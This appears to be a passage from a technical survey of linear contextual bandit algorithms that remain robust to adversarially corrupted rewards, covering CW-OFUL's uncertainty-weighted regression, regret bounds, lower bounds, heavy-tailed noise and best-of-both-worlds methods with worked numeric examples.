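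With infinitely many arms, even the √C∞ rate depends on the arms' geometry. A second algorithm achieves this rate, up to a logarithm, if each arm's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best arm. This holds when the best arm is a corner of a polygon. It fails on a disc, where the gap between the best arm and its neighbours shrinks with the square of the distance. For one fixed set of arms in the plane that violates the condition, every algorithm suffers regret of order C∞^(2/3) under corruption of about √T.

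## Making LinUCB tolerate corrupted rewards

The robust algorithms for separate arms rely on pulling the same arm many times, so that uncorrupted rewards can outweigh corrupted ones. LinUCB often cannot do this because the available arms keep changing. A news site's articles change daily, and the features that describe an article for one visitor may never occur again. In the model below, each round offers a new list of feature vectors x, one per available arm. All arms share one coefficient vector θ, and an arm's expected reward is x·θ.

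### Why elimination needs a fixed set of arms

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka et al., 2020) extends arm elimination to linear rewards with a fixed set of arms. In each epoch, its Robust Phased Elimination algorithm picks remaining arms whose features cover all directions well and plays each at least a minimum number of times. It then estimates θ and drops the arms that trail the best by more than a margin, which includes an allowance for false rewards proportional to the corruption budget.

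Neither step works if the arms change. The site cannot play a feature vector 500 times if it appears only once, and dropping today's article does not shorten tomorrow's list. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives this as the reason most earlier robust algorithms do not extend to contextual bandits. A contextual algorithm has to learn from whatever contexts arrive, and it may see some directions very rarely.

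### One false reward in a new direction

Suppose two features record how much an article is about politics and about chess. LinUCB has shown 100 politics articles, with features (1, 0), and now shows its first chess article, with features (0, 1). The reader clicks, but an attacker deletes the click. LinUCB's matrix V = I + Σ x xᵀ then has diagonal entries 101 for politics and 2 for chess, and the deletion lowers the estimated coefficient for chess from 1/2 to 0. If LinUCB had shown a 101st politics article instead, deleting a click on it would have lowered the estimate for politics by only 1/102.

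LinUCB allows for some error by giving each estimate a confidence interval. For a context x, the interval's half-width is β times the *uncertainty* √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where β is a setting. The uncertainty is 0.71 for chess and 0.10 for politics, so the interval for chess is much wider. But relative to the uncertainty, the false reward moved the chess estimate by 0.71 and would have moved the politics estimate by only 0.10. One deleted click is therefore about seven times as effective at pushing the true value out of the interval when the direction is new.

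An obvious remedy, used by Zhao and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, is to increase β by an amount proportional to the budget C. This keeps the true θ inside the confidence set but widens the interval for every visitor in every round. The regret bound is of order dC√T for d features, so corruption multiplies the ordinary regret. With 20 features, a million rounds and 100 units of corruption, dC√T is 2 million, twice the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative.

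### Giving uncertain observations less weight

He and colleagues keep the confidence set narrow by limiting how much any single reward can move the estimate. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, uses weighted ridge regression. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes V = λI + Σ w x xᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ w r x from all earlier rounds, where r is the observed reward, w the weight of that round and λ the ridge penalty.
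2. It chooses the available arm with the highest x·θ̂ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), as LinUCB does.
3. It gives the new observation the weight

w = min(1, τ / √(xᵀV⁻¹x))

An observation gets full weight if its uncertainty was at most τ, and less weight the further its uncertainty was above τ. The table applies this rule to the deleted click, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.1. The weighted algorithm has also reduced the weights of the earlier politics articles.

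| Method | Article | Weight | Shift in the estimate | Uncertainty afterwards | Shift / uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | politics | 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LinUCB | chess | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weighted | politics | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Weighted | chess | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

With weights, a false reward of size 1 can move an estimate by at most 0.1 times the estimate's uncertainty, whichever direction the attacker picks. But the algorithm also learns less from genuine rewards. After the first chess article, it is almost as uncertain about chess as before, so it will have to show more chess articles.

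The confidence set needs only a small extension. He and colleagues set

β = R√(d log((1 + TL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S + τC

where R is the noise level, L and S are upper limits on the lengths of x and θ, and δ is the failure probability. The first two terms are there without corruption. The recommended settings are λ = R²/S² and τ = R(√d + 1)/C, which make the third term R(√d + 1), however large the budget is. For 20 features, a million rounds, R = 0.5, L = S = 1 and δ = 1%, β rises from about 10.4 to 13.2.

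### Where the dC comes from

The error in θ̂ has three parts, due to noise, the ridge penalty and corruption. The proof measures each part by its largest effect on any predicted reward, relative to the uncertainty of that prediction.

1. Changing a reward by c, when its weight is w and its uncertainty is u, contributes at most |c| × w × u. The weight formula makes w × u at most τ, and later data can only reduce u. All the false rewards together therefore contribute at most τC, which is the extra term in β.
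2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ then stays in the confidence set, and the regret of a round is at most 2βu.
3. Over the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to order √(dT), as in LinUCB.
4. In the other rounds w = τ/u, so u equals w × u²/τ. The sum of w × u² is at most of order d log T, because each such observation also enlarges V. These uncertainties therefore add up to order d/τ.
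5. The total regret is of order β(√(dT) + d/τ). Since β is of order √d and τ of order √d/C, this comes to

d√T + dC

up to logarithmic factors. The dC arises in the fourth step, from observations that count for less than 1. It is the price of learning slowly from them, and the algorithm may pay it even if nobody attacks. The bound holds against an attacker who sees the chosen arm and its reward before altering it. If the best available arm always leads the others by at least Δ, He and colleagues also prove a bound of order d²/Δ + dC.

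Bogunovic and colleagues had already shown that regret of order dC is unavoidable, even for an algorithm that knows C. The table compares the corruption terms, leaving out constants and logarithms. (Zhao and colleagues measure corruption by C∞ instead of C.)

| Algorithm | Arms | Budget known | Example: d = 20, T = 1,000,000, C = 100 | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues | fixed list | d^(3/2) C | 8,900 | d^(3/2) C + C² |
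| Zhao and colleagues | changing | dC√T | 2,000,000 | dC²√T |
| He and colleagues | changing | dC | 2,000 | d√T, for C up to √T |

Elimination still has one advantage when the list of arms is short and fixed, because its regret without corruption is of order √(dT log K) for K arms, which is lower than d√T unless K is exponentially large in d.

The constants in He and colleagues' proof are large. With the settings above and C = 100, the explicit bound on regret is about 1.24 million, and the maximum possible regret is 2 million. Without corruption, the bound would be about 515,000. The result therefore establishes how regret grows with C, but it does not guarantee low regret for a particular site over a million visits.

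### Choosing a budget

CW-OFUL needs a corruption budget before it starts. Setting this budget to √T keeps regret at order d√T for any corruption up to √T, but gives no guarantee beyond that.

The matching limit is that corruption of order R/d can force linear regret on any algorithm whose average regret without corruption is at most R on every problem. He and colleagues' proof extends one that Bogunovic and colleagues gave for two arms:

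1. There are d arms, each with a feature of its own. The first always gives 1/4 and the others 1/8.
2. Each choice of another arm costs 1/8, so the algorithm can make at most 8R such choices on average. At least one arm therefore gets no more than 8R/(d − 1) of them on average, and with probability at least 1/2 no more than 16R/(d − 1).
3. Now let that arm really give 3/8, and let the attacker report 1/8 for its first 16R/(d − 1) trials. Each lie costs 1/4, so the total is 4R/(d − 1).
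4. The algorithm sees exactly what it saw before. With probability at least 1/2 it never gets past the lies, and it loses at least 1/8 in almost every round.

With 20 features and R = 20,000 over a million rounds, the attacker needs about 4,200 units of corruption and causes regret of about 123,000.

The designer therefore has to accept higher regret when there is no attack in order to tolerate more corruption. A larger budget means a smaller τ and slower learning. R again denotes the noise level here. With R = 0.5, 20 features and a budget of 100, observations in one direction get full weight only after about 2,700 observations in that direction. With a budget of 1,000, it takes about 270,000.

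With a budget of √T, the tolerable share of false clicks also falls as the horizon T grows, from 0.1% of a million visits (1,000 clicks) to 0.01% of a hundred million (10,000 clicks).

Ding and colleagues try to avoid choosing a corruption budget in advance. For each block of rounds, EXP3 picks a budget from the list 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a widened LinUCB runs with that budget. The leading term of their bound is √d(C + 1)T^(3/4). Even without corruption, this is about 141,000 for 20 features and a million rounds, compared with 20,000 for d√T. Zhao and colleagues dispute the 2021 version of the proof, arguing that it takes a guarantee for runs that use the right budget throughout and applies it to runs that switch between budgets. The version published in 2022 restarts the regression in each block, so the objection may no longer apply.

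If the attacker must act before the draw, the operator can avoid the choice. He et al. point out that their algorithm, combined with the method of Wei, Dann and Zimmert, then has regret of order d√T + dC∞ even when C∞ is unknown.

### Rewards with extreme noise

He and colleagues assume that very large random errors are extremely rare, as they are for clicks or normally distributed rewards. But financial returns can have *heavy-tailed* noise, in which extreme values are much more common. In *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, Tani and Futami (March 2026) handle both corruption and heavy tails. They assume only that the average of |noise|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, which at ε = 1 means finite variance.

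Their algorithm replaces squared error with the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an extreme reward has a limited pull on the estimate. It also divides each error by a scale that grows with the budget and the uncertainty. This reduces an uncertain observation's influence by about the same factor as He and colleagues' weights. The regret is of order

d T^(1/(1+ε)) + d T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) × max(1, C)

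For ε = 1, the bound is again d√T + dC. For ε = 0.4 and a million rounds, the factor multiplying C is about 19 times as large. The algorithm needs an upper limit on the corruption level, though not the exact level, and the bound then depends on that limit.

In tests with 10 features, 20 arms and 5,000 rounds, an attacker flipped the sign of the expected reward until the corruption reached 100. With finite-variance noise, the new algorithm had about the same regret as GAdaOFUL, an earlier robust method. It ran several orders of magnitude faster because GAdaOFUL refits all past data in every round. With infinite-variance noise, GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost linearly even without an attack, while the new algorithm's grew sublinearly with and without one.

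### Tests against plain LinUCB, and the effect of varied contexts

Bogunovic and colleagues ran LinUCB and Robust Phased Elimination against attackers with the same budget of 150. The robust algorithm was not given this budget. The experiments used 50 fixed arms, 5 features and 40,000 rounds. One attack flipped the sign of the expected rewards, and another returned a reward of −1 whenever the algorithm played one of the three or five best remaining arms.

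LinUCB and the robust algorithm ended with similar average regret over ten runs. In LinUCB's two worst runs, regret was still rising linearly at the end, while in the robust algorithm's two worst runs it had levelled off. The attacks on LinUCB began in the first round. Those on the robust algorithm began later, when its allowance for corruption had fallen below 150, because it drops arms so cautiously at first that an early attack would be wasted.

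When contexts vary enough, an algorithm may need no special protection. Bogunovic and colleagues study a *greedy* algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward and never explores on purpose. If random variation in the contexts keeps supplying data in every direction, its regret is of order

(√(dT) + C)/λ₀

up to logarithms, without knowledge of C. Here λ₀ measures how well the contexts of the chosen arms cover the least covered direction. This fits the chess example, where the false reward did so much damage because there was no other data on chess. But λ₀ is at most 1/d if contexts have length 1 or less, so the bound grows quickly with the number of features. Ding and colleagues object that the condition rarely holds, because an algorithm's own choices make its data one-sided.

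In a test with 25 arms, 5,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 50, the greedy algorithm's regret under the sign-flipping attack kept rising linearly when the contexts had no added variation. When random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added to the contexts, regret was nearly flat by the end. LinUCB and Thompson sampling seemed to benefit similarly. All three also recovered on MovieLens data, where each of 20,000 rounds offered 30 random films out of 1,682 and the budget was 150. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that stronger attacks may exist.

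### Best of both worlds with contexts

All these methods assume that θ stays fixed apart from the corruption. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kuroki et al., 2023) allows an oblivious adversary to change the coefficients in every round. It gives each arm its own coefficients and requires the contexts to be independent draws from one distribution.

The simpler algorithm, FTRL-LC, estimates every arm's total loss for the current visitor's context and turns these totals into probabilities as EXP3 does, with some uniform exploration added. Dividing the observed loss by the arm's probability is not enough, because the algorithm must also correct for which contexts it saw with that arm. FTRL-LC approximates this correction by drawing sample contexts, so it needs access to their distribution.

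Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, for arbitrary coefficients. For fixed coefficients it is of order

R = (K/Δ) × (d + log T/λ) × log(KT) × log T

where λ now measures how much the contexts vary in their least varied direction. Corruption adds a term of order √(CR), where C adds up the largest change to any arm's coefficients in each round. The changes must be linear in the context and come before the draw, and the bound concerns observed regret, so it covers much weaker attackers than He and colleagues' result.

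The logarithmic rate improves on the adversarial bound only over very long horizons. For 10 arms, 20 features, a gap of 0.1, the best possible λ of 1/20 and a million rounds, R is about 6.6 million and the adversarial bound is about 307,000, leaving out constants. R becomes smaller only after a few billion rounds. The gap must also be at least Δ for every possible context. If contexts vary continuously, the same arm must be best in all of them, because the gap shrinks to zero wherever the best arm changes.

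Kuroki and colleagues trace one of the extra logarithms to the entropy penalty and suggest trying other penalties. *LC-Tsallis-INF* (2024) extends the Tsallis-INF approach to linear contextual bandits. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) extends the entropy method to choosing several arms at once, such as a page of articles.

*A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) turns EXP4, which works with a list of policies, into a best-of-both-worlds algorithm. The new algorithm starts with one policy as the candidate. In each round, a two-armed bandit algorithm similar to Tsallis-INF either follows the candidate or lets EXP4 choose among the other policies. If another policy accounts for more than half of the choices over a long enough period, it becomes the candidate and the procedure restarts.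 Once the candidate is the best policy, regret comes only from rounds in which the algorithm does not follow it, and a self-bounding argument like the one for Tsallis-INF applies.

With N policies, the regret is of order √(KT log N) on arbitrary rewards and K log N × log T/Δ on stochastic ones, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. The best policy must therefore be unique. Dann and colleagues say their method itself needs a unique best policy, whereas for some other algorithms only the proof does. Corruption before the draw adds the square root of the product of C and the stochastic bound.

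With two articles, ten policies, a gap Δ of 0.05 and a million rounds, the stochastic rate is about 1,270 and the adversarial rate about 2,150. Large lists of policies do not benefit from the stochastic rate. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each visitor, there are 1,024 types of visitor and 2^1024 policies, some of which differ from the best policy for only one type. Even if the right article is better by 0.1 for every type, Δ is then about 0.0001. The stochastic rate is about 200 million, and the adversarial rate about 38,000. Like EXP4, the algorithm must also keep a weight for every policy. It would need about 10^540 weights to cover a linear problem with 10 arms and 20 features over a million rounds, which is why Kuroki and colleagues work with the coefficients directly.
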